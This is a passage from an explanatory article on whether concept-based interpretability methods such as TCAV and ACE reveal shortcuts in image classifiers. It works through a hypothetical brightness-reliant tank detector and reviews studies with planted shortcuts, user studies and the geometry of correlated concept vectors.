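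In the fourth row of the table, the comparison pictures are as bright as the hull pieces, so the CAV is (1, 0) and the derivative is exactly zero. But ACE repeats the calculation with different comparison pictures, and their average brightness varies a little. If a batch averages 0.98, the CAV tilts slightly towards brightness and the derivative is positive for every photograph, whereas a batch that averages 1.02 makes every derivative negative. The score is therefore 1 for some batches and 0 for others. It averages about 0.5 and fails the significance test, which is the right result for a tank hull. This is an extreme case of the instability that *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* describes.

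These jumps may also happen in practice. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) ran ACE on networks that classify images of skin tissue. One concept, which failed the significance test, had an average score of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.48 over 100 runs. If every run had given either 0 or 1, the standard deviation would have been 0.50, so nearly all the scores must have been close to 0 or 1. A reader who saw only the average might have thought the concept had a moderate influence.

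### Why the sky might come top

The example treats all the pieces of a sunny photograph as equally bright, but army tanks are usually dark green. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, with the hull averaging 90 and the sky 200. ACE pads each piece with grey of value 117, so if a piece fills 60% of the frame, the padded hull averages 101 and the padded sky 167. If the army's tank photographs average 170 and its forest photographs 70, comparison pictures drawn equally from both average 120. The padded sky is brighter than that and scores 1.0, while the padded hull is darker and scores 0, as if the hull were evidence that no tank is present.

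ACE would then rank the clusters by lightness, with sky, pale road and sunlit leaves above hull, tracks and trunks. Someone who laid out all the clusters in order might notice the pattern, but they would also have to rule out effects of the grey padding. Sauter and colleagues found that their networks treated the outline of a piece against the padding as a sign of cancer, and some concepts scored highly for the wrong class. The problem disappeared when they trained the networks on images with random grey patches.

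The engineers would more likely conclude that the classifier relies on the sky, since the sky would have a top score and be easy to recognise. Fraser's version of the legend gives the same explanation. This explanation is close enough to the truth to be convincing, but it could lead to a bad repair. If the engineers cropped the sky out of every photograph and retrained, the new network could still use brightness by telling sunlit leaves from dark ones.

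*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports similar near misses with a different method, which chooses from a user-supplied list of concepts. When the real shortcut wasn't on the list, the method picked concepts that resembled it or occurred with it. The paper describes this as reasonable information for users. "Sky" would be a useful hint to someone who then thought of the weather, but not to someone who took it literally.

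### A logo would be easier

Now suppose that every tank photograph has a photographer's logo in one corner, and the classifier uses only the logo. Let the two activations represent tank and logo. Whole photographs with tanks are (1, 1) and those without are (0, 0), so the two features are perfectly correlated, as tanks and brightness were. But a piece cut from the corner with the logo is (0, 1), and a piece of hull is (1, 0).

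With comparison pictures that average (0.5, 0.5), the CAV for the logo is (−0.71, 0.71) and the CAV for the hull is (0.71, −0.71). The gradient is (0, 1), so the derivative is 0.71 for the logo and −0.71 for the hull. The logo scores 1.0 and the hull scores 0. ACE gets the right answer because SLIC cuts out the hull without the logo in the corner, which breaks the correlation between them. Cutting up the photographs can't separate brightness from the hull in this way, because every piece keeps its brightness.

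Sauter and colleagues ran a very similar test by drawing a small red square in the upper left corner of every image of cancerous tissue. They then trained a network, which classified the test images perfectly. ACE produced a cluster in which every piece showed the square. Four concepts had significant scores of 1.0 for cancer, apparently including the square, so the score alone didn't distinguish it from the other three. But a doctor would know at once that red squares don't occur naturally in skin.

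A solid red square is about the easiest shortcut for SLIC to cut out. Other shortcuts, even local ones, can be lost before the scoring begins. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a test with a hospital tag planted on medical images. The segmentation programs separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples, and they were ineffective for planted stripes and blur. At a 25% rate, about 12 of ACE's 50 photographs would yield a clean piece showing the tag. Even if all three cuts of each of those 12 produced one, there would be about 36 pieces, too few to pass ACE's filter for a cluster from so few photographs. The cluster might still pass if it also included pieces that showed the tag with some of its surroundings.

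### Stained slides and leaf photographs

The published experiment closest to the tank case also comes from Sauter and colleagues. They trained a network to distinguish melanoma from other skin cancers. All the melanoma images came from one collection and all the others from another. The collections differed in staining and scanner, and the melanoma images were darker on average. The network classified the test images perfectly. ACE found one significant concept, with a score of 1.0, and Sauter and colleagues concluded that ACE had correctly identified the difference between the collections.

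They admit that the concept was hard to recognise by eye. To confirm their reading, they printed the class of every piece in the cluster and found that all of them came from the same collection. This is weak evidence, because every melanoma image came from that collection, so a cluster of genuine melanoma cells would have given the same result. A comparison with another of their networks is more persuasive. When they evened out the colours before training, accuracy fell to 94.3% and ACE found clusters of cell nuclei. In the network trained on unaltered colours, the concept seemed not to depend on the shape or texture of the cells. This suggests that the concept was staining or brightness, but the tank detector's auditor would probably have no second network to compare.

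Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, ran ACE on a network that recognises plant diseases from photographs of leaves. The concepts for apple scab included pieces of light purple background, while the background pieces for spider mites on tomatoes were darker and grey-brown. Other clusters showed shadows that the leaves cast on the background. Amara and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use these differences in colour and lighting, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by altering the backgrounds. Their photographs also suited ACE unusually well, because each showed a leaf against a plain background that SLIC could separate from it. A photograph of a forest has no such background, and the lighting affects the whole scene.

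### What a careful user could try

A simple precaution is to run ACE on both classes and compare the results, much as Amara and colleagues compared backgrounds. In the example with two activations, bright leaves score 1.0 for "tank" and dark leaves score 1.0 for "no tank". Leaves in general can't be evidence for both answers, so the user should look for a difference between the two sets. They can do this without suspecting brightness, as long as they doubt the names they gave the clusters. The two sets may also differ in season or type of tree, and ACE wouldn't show which difference mattered.

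The user could also change the comparison pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes relative CAVs, which separate one concept from related concepts instead of from random pictures. A relative CAV for stripes, for example, might separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. Someone using ACE could compare each cluster, such as the hull pieces, with all the other pieces from the tank photographs. Both sets would have grey padding, and if the pieces were equally bright, brightness would not separate the sets, so every cluster would fail the significance test. If a classifier is perfectly accurate but has no significant concepts, it may well rely on something that all the pieces share. To try this, the user needs to suspect only that some property of the whole photograph matters. But real pieces differ in lightness, so some clusters would probably still pass the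 test, and an empty list could also mean that ACE had failed.

Someone who already suspected brightness could control for it by comparing the hull with sunny scenes that contain no tanks. The army has no such photographs and would have to get them elsewhere. Building a CAV for brightness from the army's own pictures is harder still. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a CAV for a shortcut leaves out the legitimate features if the pictures with and without the shortcut both represent the class well. For tanks, that would require photographs of tanks in the dark, which the army doesn't have.

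The user could instead add a hand-made "dark" concept and score it with TCAV. If neither set contains tanks, dark scenes average (0, 0) and bright ones (0, 1), so the CAV is (0, −1) and the concept scores 0 for "tank". This correctly shows that darkness makes the detector less likely to report a tank. To show that the presence of a tank doesn't matter, the user would also have to compare tanks at dusk with woods at dusk, and that concept should score at chance. The army's photographs wouldn't work for either comparison, because a "dark" concept made from its forests and tanks would be the same as a "no tank" concept.

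TCAV can detect a real network's reliance on brightness when given a hand-made brightness concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, after brightening 20% of the images in one group. One network's accuracy fell from 79% to 46% when they brightened all the test images, so it relied on brightness. They then compared each X-ray with its brightened copy to find the direction in activation space for the change. The TCAV score for that direction differed from the neutral 0.5 by 0.46, out of a possible 0.5. But Pahde and colleagues had planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew which direction to test.

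Edited copies are better than dark pictures from a search engine, because many of those would show night scenes and the CAV would point partly towards street lamps. But editing an image can also hide what it shows. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), which also builds CAVs from pairs of images with and without an added feature, notes that adding a green box to a picture of a bird can hide the beak, and uses large sets of pairs to reduce the problem. Darkening a photograph can similarly hide a tank. Anyone who has made darkened copies of the tank photographs can also skip the CAV and run the copies through the classifier.

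## Do concept explanations reveal shortcuts that researchers planted?

We know what the tank detector learned only because we invented the example. Researchers can be nearly as certain about a real network if they plant a shortcut in its training data. They add a signal, such as a caption or a coloured square, to the training pictures of a class, and train the network. Then they confirm that the network relies on the signal, run the explanation method, and check whether its output reveals the signal.

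Researchers need to confirm that a network relies on the shortcut they planted, because it may not. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares each network's performance on recordings with and without the planted sound. The explanation has to name that sound only if the network did significantly better with it. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses a weaker standard. It tests TCAV on networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, on the assumption that "necktie" should score low for the class "blonde". A network could use neckties as a shortcut for predicting hair colour, but it may not have done so. A middling score for "necktie" could therefore mean either that TCAV failed or that the network ignores neckties.

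Comparing two networks can test an explanation method without anyone knowing what the exact scores should be. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes BAM, a dataset of objects pasted into scenes. One network learns to recognise the objects and another learns to recognise the scenes. A sound method should give objects a higher score in the object network than in the scene network.

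### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in this way in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how reliable the captions were. In one training set the caption always named the right class, while in another each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it could recognise the object, and if it fell, the network had depended on the caption.

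The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption was always right, and the picture had a high score. For cucumbers, networks given less reliable captions were more accurate on pictures without captions and had higher scores for the picture.

When the captions were always right, cabs and the word "cab" were completely correlated in the training data, yet TCAV could still show which one the network used. Kim and colleagues built the caption CAVs from pictures in which they had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, which left the word "cab" without a cab. The same method would only partly work for tanks, because shuffling can't produce a tank without the brightness that accompanies it. Shuffling does destroy the tank in a photograph while leaving the average brightness unchanged, so shuffled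 tank and forest photographs could provide a CAV for brightness (mixed with colour, which also survives shuffling).

Kim and colleagues rightly call their ground truth approximate. Their test shows whether a network can classify images without the caption shortcut, but not whether it ignores captions when they are present. A network that recognises cabs without captions might still answer "cucumber" when a picture of a cab carries that word.

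The 50 people who did little better than chance with heat maps were looking at these same networks. Each person saw the maps for one network and rated, on a ten-point scale, how important the picture and the caption were to it. In one case, people rated the caption as more important for cabs, although the network relied more on the picture. The study used two kinds of heat map, and whenever one kind led people to the right answer, the other did not. Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV's correct scores, but they didn't ask anyone to interpret those scores, so the comparison isn't like for like.

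### Tags, stripes and blur

Kim and colleagues knew about the captions when they chose which concepts to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim set a harder task, in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. (This is the same Been Kim who helped design TCAV and ACE, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival.)

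Researchers trained networks to judge a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted three signals in the images: a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class, such as hands from the stage before puberty.

To measure reliance, Adebayo and colleagues added the signal to pictures that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the marked class. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that the network then assigned to that class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These cut-offs leave little doubt about which networks had learned the shortcut. But the score only shows that the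 signal is enough to trigger the class, not that the network ignores everything else. A tank detector could label 90% of brightened forest pictures "tank" and still respond to a gun barrel in a picture taken at dusk.

Adebayo and colleagues then measured three things:

- **Known signals.** They explained a network that relied on the signal, using pictures that contained it, and checked whether the explanation pointed to the signal.
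- **Unknown signals.** They used pictures without the signal and compared the explanations of a network that relied on it with those of a normal network. If the explanations are alike, nothing warns the user.
- **False alarms.** They used pictures with the signal and compared the same two kinds of network. If the explanations are alike, the method may accuse a network that ignores the signal.

The researchers generated concept explanations with TCAV rather than ACE. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions a radiologist would inspect, including the wrist and finger joints. The researchers trained each CAV 100 times and used a statistical test to check whether two sets of TCAV scores differed by more than chance would explain.

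TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, when the planted signal was itself one of the concepts tested. When only the ordinary concepts were tested, the scores for networks that relied on any of the signals didn't differ significantly from those for normal networks. A network could therefore assign almost any tagged hand to the same stage and still have scores for wrists and finger joints similar to a normal network's.

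The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same. The planted signals also marked only one class, so a network still needed the bones to tell the other four stages apart, which may have kept the ordinary scores steady. But the test was easier for TCAV than most audits would be, because an auditor usually has one suspicious network and no normal version to compare it with.

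The false-alarm result is harder to interpret. For the tag, the test showed no significant difference between the two kinds of network, which should count against TCAV by the paper's own definition. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, citing a further test on the average scores. They may be right, but their measure, as defined, doesn't support that conclusion.

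Heat maps also matched the tag much better than the blur. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the planted signal, four kinds of heat map scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag on hand X-rays and between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For normal networks that classified dogs, the maps' scores for the tag were between 0.73 and 0.81.

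The only part of ACE that Adebayo and colleagues tested was the segmentation step, which did poorly. They expect ACE to find signals that segmentation can isolate and to miss the others.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

A statistical test may miss a clue that a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw heat maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

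| What participants saw | No warning, normal network | No warning, network with shortcut | Warning, normal network | Warning, network with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the network with the shortcut only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores and the signal was visible. Without a warning, no explanation led them to reject it conclusively.

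The explanations may have had some effect on people who weren't warned. Those who saw heat maps or TCAV scores gave the network with the shortcut a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. But a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence in this study, because people who were warned and saw only predictions rated the network with the shortcut one point higher than the normal one, 4 against 3. The difference among warned people between a 2 with TCAV scores and a 4 with predictions alone is more convincing.

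People may also see a shortcut in an explanation and not mind it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether a person near a railway track was in danger. The AI explained each decision with five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the explanation implied that the AI was using the background. A training video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about how well an AI will handle new pictures. They still rated the AI about equally whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Fourteen participants clearly preferred the same background, five preferred variation, and 40 showed no clear preference.

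The study used neither a real network nor ACE, and participants judged how well the AI had done its job rather than searching for shortcuts. But the pictures resemble what ACE would show for the tank class, where every fragment comes from a sunny photograph, so a viewer could easily overlook the sunshine.

### How close is blur to darkness?

Of the three planted signals, blur is the closest to the tank case. Like darkness, it only changes pixels that are already in the picture, so a segmentation program has no object to cut out, whereas a tag or a stripe adds something an auditor can point to.

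Darkness would probably be even harder for ACE to isolate than blur. Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background and left the hand or dog sharp, so a method that compares pieces of the same picture could in principle separate the sharp pieces from the blurred ones. A gloomy photograph, by contrast, is darker throughout, including the tank.

Darkness is probably easier than blur for TCAV to detect, because a network can estimate brightness by averaging pixels, whereas blur shows up as missing detail. Pahde and colleagues used TCAV to detect reliance on brightness, so its failure on blur doesn't imply that it would fail on a hand-made brightness concept. Darkness is also easier for people to see. Adebayo and colleagues describe the blur as non-visible, but anyone who compares the army's tank photographs with its forest photographs can see that one set is brighter.

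### More tests with known answers

Few tests of this kind have run ACE from start to finish. Sauter and colleagues ran it on tissue images with the red square, and ACE found the square. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) ran ACE on artificial images in which five known shapes determined the class. *CRAFT* (2022) gave people ACE's explanations of a husky and wolf classifier with a known bias, the classic case in which the classifier uses snow to identify wolves. People did better with the paper's own method, also called CRAFT, than with ACE. Squares, shapes and snow all occupy a particular part of the picture, so even a perfect result on these tests would be little evidence that ACE can reveal a shortcut based on brightness.

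Most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 examine other methods. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which replaces the last step of a trained network. It measures how far each picture lies along each CAV in a list, then trains a simple classifier to predict the class from a weighted sum of those measurements. The weights and measurements serve as the explanation. Aysel and colleagues did not run ACE or plant a shortcut. They checked the explanations against bird photographs in which people had labelled 112 concepts, such as "black throat", and marked the positions of 12 body parts.

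They first checked whether the concepts in the explanation were in the picture. The most important concept was present only 49% of the time, or 55% when the classifier had named the right bird. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black. Some of these cases may not be mistakes. A negative measurement multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of a class, so "white throat" could rank high because the bird doesn't have one. But a reader who saw only the list of concepts would still think the bird had a white throat.

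They then checked whether the method located concepts in the right part of the picture. The twelfth of the picture that responded most strongly to the top concept contained the centre of the relevant body part 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for a region placed at random. When they widened the region to half the picture, it contained the centre 59% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. One map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the bird's leg.

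Aysel and colleagues blame this partly on concepts that occur together, because a CAV for "hooves" may respond to other features that hoofed animals share. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also finds that CAVs often separate their example pictures accurately while relying heavily on correlated features. A tank detector could do badly on tests like the bird ones for the same reason, but it could also pass them. Every tank photograph shows a hull, and a map could locate the hull perfectly without showing whether the classifier uses it.

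Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested reliance more directly in *Hide and Seek*. They ran TCAV and post-hoc concept bottlenecks, but not ACE, on portraits from CelebA and on everyday scenes. They gave each class its own coloured block, always in the same position, and trained 11 networks with the block on 0% to 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10%. As the share rose, the networks relied more on the block and did worse on clean pictures than on pictures with it. At 100%, the block and the label were completely correlated in every class, which is closer to the tank case than a tag on one class out of five.

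Tokas and colleagues did not score the block itself. They expected the scores of the real concepts to shrink as the networks came to depend on the block. TCAV's scores did not correlate significantly with this dependence. The correlation was 0.27 for the portraits and −0.42 for the scenes, where a good method should come close to 1. One possible reason is that standard TCAV scores don't measure the size of a concept's influence. The three concept bottlenecks were no more reliable. Two had a positive correlation for portraits and a negative one for scenes, and the third was negative for both.

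Hide and Seek, the method Tokas and colleagues propose, did much better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. It finds the patches of a picture that best match a concept, hides them, and measures how much the class probability falls. This would be hard to apply to brightness, which is a property of every patch, and the method excludes pictures in which hiding the concept would cover everything. An auditor who saw the scores for the real concepts fall would also learn only that the network was using something else. The army has only one network, and Tokas and colleagues had to compare 11 to see the scores fall.

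Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, tested a method that discovers concepts automatically, as ACE does, but breaks activations down into recurring patterns instead of clustering image segments. They did not test ACE itself. In their training data, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The method found directions that corresponded to the colour of handwritten digits and to the backgrounds of bird photographs. The digit result is more encouraging for the tank case because colour, like brightness, is not a separate object. On portraits in which hair colour was correlated with gender, the discovered concepts corresponded only weakly to gender.

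To decide which concepts are shortcuts, Vitry and colleagues look at the network's mistakes. They nudge the activations towards the right answer and record which concepts appear or disappear. A waterbird on land, for instance, may need more "sea" before the network recognises it. The tank detector makes no mistakes on the army's photographs, so the method would have nothing to work with unless someone supplied tanks in gloomy weather. (*ICON decomposition* (2026) also reports success on simulated data with known answers, using a method of its own.)

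### Is it enough to confirm a suspicion?

TCAV can still be useful for confirming suspicions. Hospitals already know that networks can use tags and scanners as shortcuts, so they could test every new network for them. In the dog study, participants who had been warned made better decisions with TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues themselves recommend TCAV for visible signals if the user knows the signal and tests it against the class it goes with.

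But their own spurious score confirms a suspicion more directly. An auditor can paste a suspected hospital tag onto clean X-rays and count how many the model then classifies differently, much like testing with darkened copies of the tank photographs. TCAV is more useful when a property is hard to add to a picture but easy to illustrate with examples, as with "female" and the class "apron".

Good results on a planted shortcut can also depend on someone having put the shortcut on the list of concepts. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) pasted a letter onto pictures of cars and planes, included the planted letters in its list of concepts, and found that the letter's importance fell across three networks as it should. (Its method is called U-ACE but is not a version of ACE.) In a user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*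 (2025), people removed suspicious concepts from a list to which the researchers had already added some likely shortcuts. Methods such as ACE discover concepts automatically, but *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that someone still has to inspect the results to decide which direction represents the artefact.

An auditor could try to avoid guessing by always testing hundreds of concepts, including "dark" and "blurred". *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for caution. In a study with 125 people, participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used eight concepts, but only 57% when it used 32, and most didn't want more than 32. The concept directions also depended on the audit images. When the researchers built CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two photo collections, the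 two versions of a concept had an average similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A standard "dark" concept might therefore point in quite different directions depending on where its pictures came from.

Showing people only the highest-scoring concepts would shorten the list, but "bright" could at best tie with "tank hull", which already scores 1.0 in the two-activation example.

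## Why do the directions for correlated concepts mix, and can they be separated afterwards?

"Tank hull" gets a high score because its CAV points partly towards brightness. The angle between the CAV and the brightness direction depends on how often the pictures used to train the CAV show a tank without the usual brightness, or that brightness without a tank. A short calculation gives the angle.

### How far a CAV tilts

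A linear classifier fitted by least squares gives a CAV with a simple formula. Let μ₁ be the average activations of the concept pictures and μ₀ the average activations of the comparison pictures. Then

v ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where ∝ means "points in the same direction as". Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much the activations scatter around the average of their own set, and how much they scatter together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to activations that scatter little, because they are more reliable clues. If the activations scatter independently within each set, the formula just divides each difference in averages by that activation's variance. Other kinds of linear classifier would give slightly different angles.

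Now suppose that, in the two-activation example, some tank photographs are dark and some forest photographs are bright. Half of all the photographs contain a tank and half are bright. Each property is either 0 or 1, the correlation between them is r, and each activation equals its property plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The fraction of photographs that are bright is then (1 + r)/2 among those with tanks and (1 − r)/2 among those of forest, so the averages for the two groups differ by 1 in the tank activation and by r in the brightness activation.

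Within each set, only noise makes the tank activation vary, so its variance is 0.25. The brightness activation varies more, because each set mixes bright and dark photographs, which adds (1 − r²)/4. The formula gives

v ∝ (1/0.25, r/(0.25 + (1 − r²)/4)) ∝ (1, r/(2 − r²))

A CAV for tanks alone would be (1, 0). At r = 0.9 the formula gives (1, 0.76), which is 37 degrees away. The quicker method of subtracting one average from the other gives (1, r), which is 42 degrees away.

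| Correlation r | Dark photographs per 100 with a tank | Tilt towards brightness, linear classifier | Tilt towards brightness, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.5 | 25 | 16° | 27° |
| 0.9 | 5 | 37° | 42° |
| 1 | 0 | 45° | 45° |

For a detector that uses only brightness, the directional derivative equals the sine of the tilt, which is 0.27 at 16 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees. The TCAV score depends only on the derivative's sign, so "tank" scores 1.0 in every row except the first, even when a quarter of the tank photographs are dark.

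Less noise helps the linear classifier as long as the correlation is incomplete. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the tilt at r = 0.9 drops from 37 degrees to 9, because the five dark tanks in every hundred become easy to distinguish. The difference of averages stays at 42 degrees, since noise cancels out of the averages. At r = 1, both remain at 45 degrees. If the tanks are half hidden, the tank activation is noisier than the brightness activation, and the classifier does even worse. With variances of 1 and 0.25, its CAV for "tank" tilts by 76 degrees and is mostly a CAV for brightness.

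When the correlation is complete, "tank" and "bright" describe exactly the same photographs. The CAVs for the two concepts are therefore trained on the same two sets of photographs and point in the same direction, even though the network in the example keeps tanks and brightness on separate activations. More photographs of the same sort or a better classifier won't separate them. The auditor has to add something new, such as photographs from elsewhere, edited copies, an outline of each tank, or an assumption about how the two directions should relate. At r = 0.9, the data already include dark tanks, so the auditor only needs a method that uses them well.

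### Red triangles

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a CAV entangled with a second concept if it also separates pictures with that concept from pictures without it. To study entanglement, they built Elements, a set of artificial pictures of small shapes whose colour, brightness, size, texture and position they could control. They trained one network on each of three versions. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, only triangles could be red, and they were always red.

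They then compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" in each network. The two CAVs had no positive similarity in the first network and a little in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept, as the calculation predicts for complete correlation.

Concepts that exclude each other often had CAVs pointing in roughly opposite directions. Each element in these pictures can have only one colour, so the CAV for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green". Darkness and tanks also exclude each other in the army's photographs.

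Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for this class across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high. That network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red and call the score misleading.

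They may be right, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. In the second version everything red is a triangle, so a network could label every red striped shape a "striped triangle" without making a mistake, and would need another sign only for the blue and green ones. To find out whether the network used red, someone would have to paint a striped square red and see whether the score for "striped triangle" went up.

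The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of pictures. In one network that Nicolson and colleagues tested, "cross" seemed to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although the classifiers behind the CAVs were more than 93% accurate at every layer. The layers of a network usually include nonlinear steps, such as setting all negative values to zero. The same change along a CAV can therefore have different effects on different pictures, and no single direction in the next layer reproduces it for all of them. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking the similarities between the CAVs of related concepts, and remembering that a high score may come from entanglement.

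Checking the similarity between CAVs would reveal the problem in the tank case, but only if someone had built a CAV for brightness as well as one for tanks. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) applies such checks to a network that recognises melanoma. The thesis compares CAVs built against random pictures with CAVs built against pictures labelled as lacking the medical sign.

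### Accurate without a single horse

A user might check for a tilted CAV by testing the classifier behind it, assuming that a classifier that can tell pictures with horses from pictures without them must have learned to recognize the horses themselves. *Probing the Probes* tests this assumption on 148 kinds of object, using an ordinary ImageNet network.

For each object, the researchers trained a classifier on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. For "horse", these might be meadows with fences. They trained a second classifier to separate these 50 pictures from the original 50 without the object. Neither set contained the object, but the second classifier still distinguished pictures with the object from pictures without it 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers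 and 50% for guessing.

The two CAVs for each object also had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". But both CAVs use the same 50 comparison pictures, so their similarity would be about 0.5 even if those pictures and the two sets of concept pictures differed only by chance. The 74% is stronger evidence, because it comes from pictures that neither classifier had trained on. Some of the shared features may also be legitimate clues, such as the four legs and long head of a cow mistaken for a horse.

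A second test replaced the background of each test picture with a random scene. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, so they had apparently relied heavily on the background, though part of the fall may be because pasted pictures look unnatural. For "building", the CAVs often responded to the upper corners of the picture, and the researchers suspect they were detecting sky.

One of the alternatives trains the CAV so that its response at each position matches an outline of the object, which makes it less likely to respond to the road beneath a car. On the pictures with random backgrounds, these CAVs reached 59%, or 61% in a version that did not use position. That is still poor, and on normal pictures they did worse than ordinary CAVs.

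Outlines would give the army information that the labels lack. The tank and the trees beside it are in the same weather, so comparing parts of one photograph makes brightness less likely to affect the direction. But the training also uses forest photographs, which are all dark and labelled "no tank" at every position, so some of the tilt would remain. The method also can't produce a CAV for brightness, because brightness has no outline.

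Even the test with wrongly accepted pictures would fail in the tank case, because the army has no tank-free photographs that the classifier mistakes for tanks, such as pictures of sunny, empty woods.

### Averages instead of boundaries

Pahde and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the use of classifiers. A classifier is trained to separate two sets of pictures, and the direction that best separates them may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears.

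Suppose glare on the lens raises two activations equally and is unrelated to tanks. The first activation equals tank plus glare, and the second equals glare alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the tank signal, so a good classifier has the weights (1, −1). But adding a tank to the scene changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the classifier's weights. If a network's score rises only with the second activation, using those weights as the tank direction would make tanks appear to lower the score, although they have no effect on it.

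Pahde and colleagues therefore use the difference of averages, which they call a pattern-based CAV and *ICON decomposition* calls a signal-based CAV. Glare is equally common in both sets, so it cancels out and leaves (1, 0). In Pahde and colleagues' tests on three image collections, these CAVs were closer to the true direction than the classifiers' CAVs at every layer of the network they examined, though the classifiers' CAVs were better at separating the pictures. They found the true direction from matched pairs of pictures, as with the brightened X-rays.

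Pattern-based CAVs also improved the TCAV scores. In a dataset of artificial birds, a single part, such as the beak or the wing, defined each class, and the other parts were random. A network had to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, compared with only one of the three with the classifiers' CAVs.

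Pahde and colleagues also used the CAVs to repair the networks that had learned to rely on brightened hand X-rays. They retrained each network with a penalty equal to the square of the directional derivative along the CAV, to make its output less sensitive to changes in that direction. The network whose accuracy had dropped to 46% on brightened X-rays recovered to 61% with the pattern-based CAV, and to no more than 50% with any of the classifiers' CAVs. In another network, the pattern-based CAV raised accuracy from 48% to 67%, but a classifier's CAV raised it to 74%. They suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction in that network.

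Averaging removes glare only because glare is unrelated to tanks. It does not remove brightness that is correlated with tanks, so the difference of averages tilts further than the classifier at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 in the table above. *Probing the Probes* reports a similar pattern in a real network. With more training pictures, the classifiers' CAVs kept improving at recognising their concept, while CAVs made from averages did not. If a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 concept pictures, the one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to it. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

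### Pushing the arrows apart

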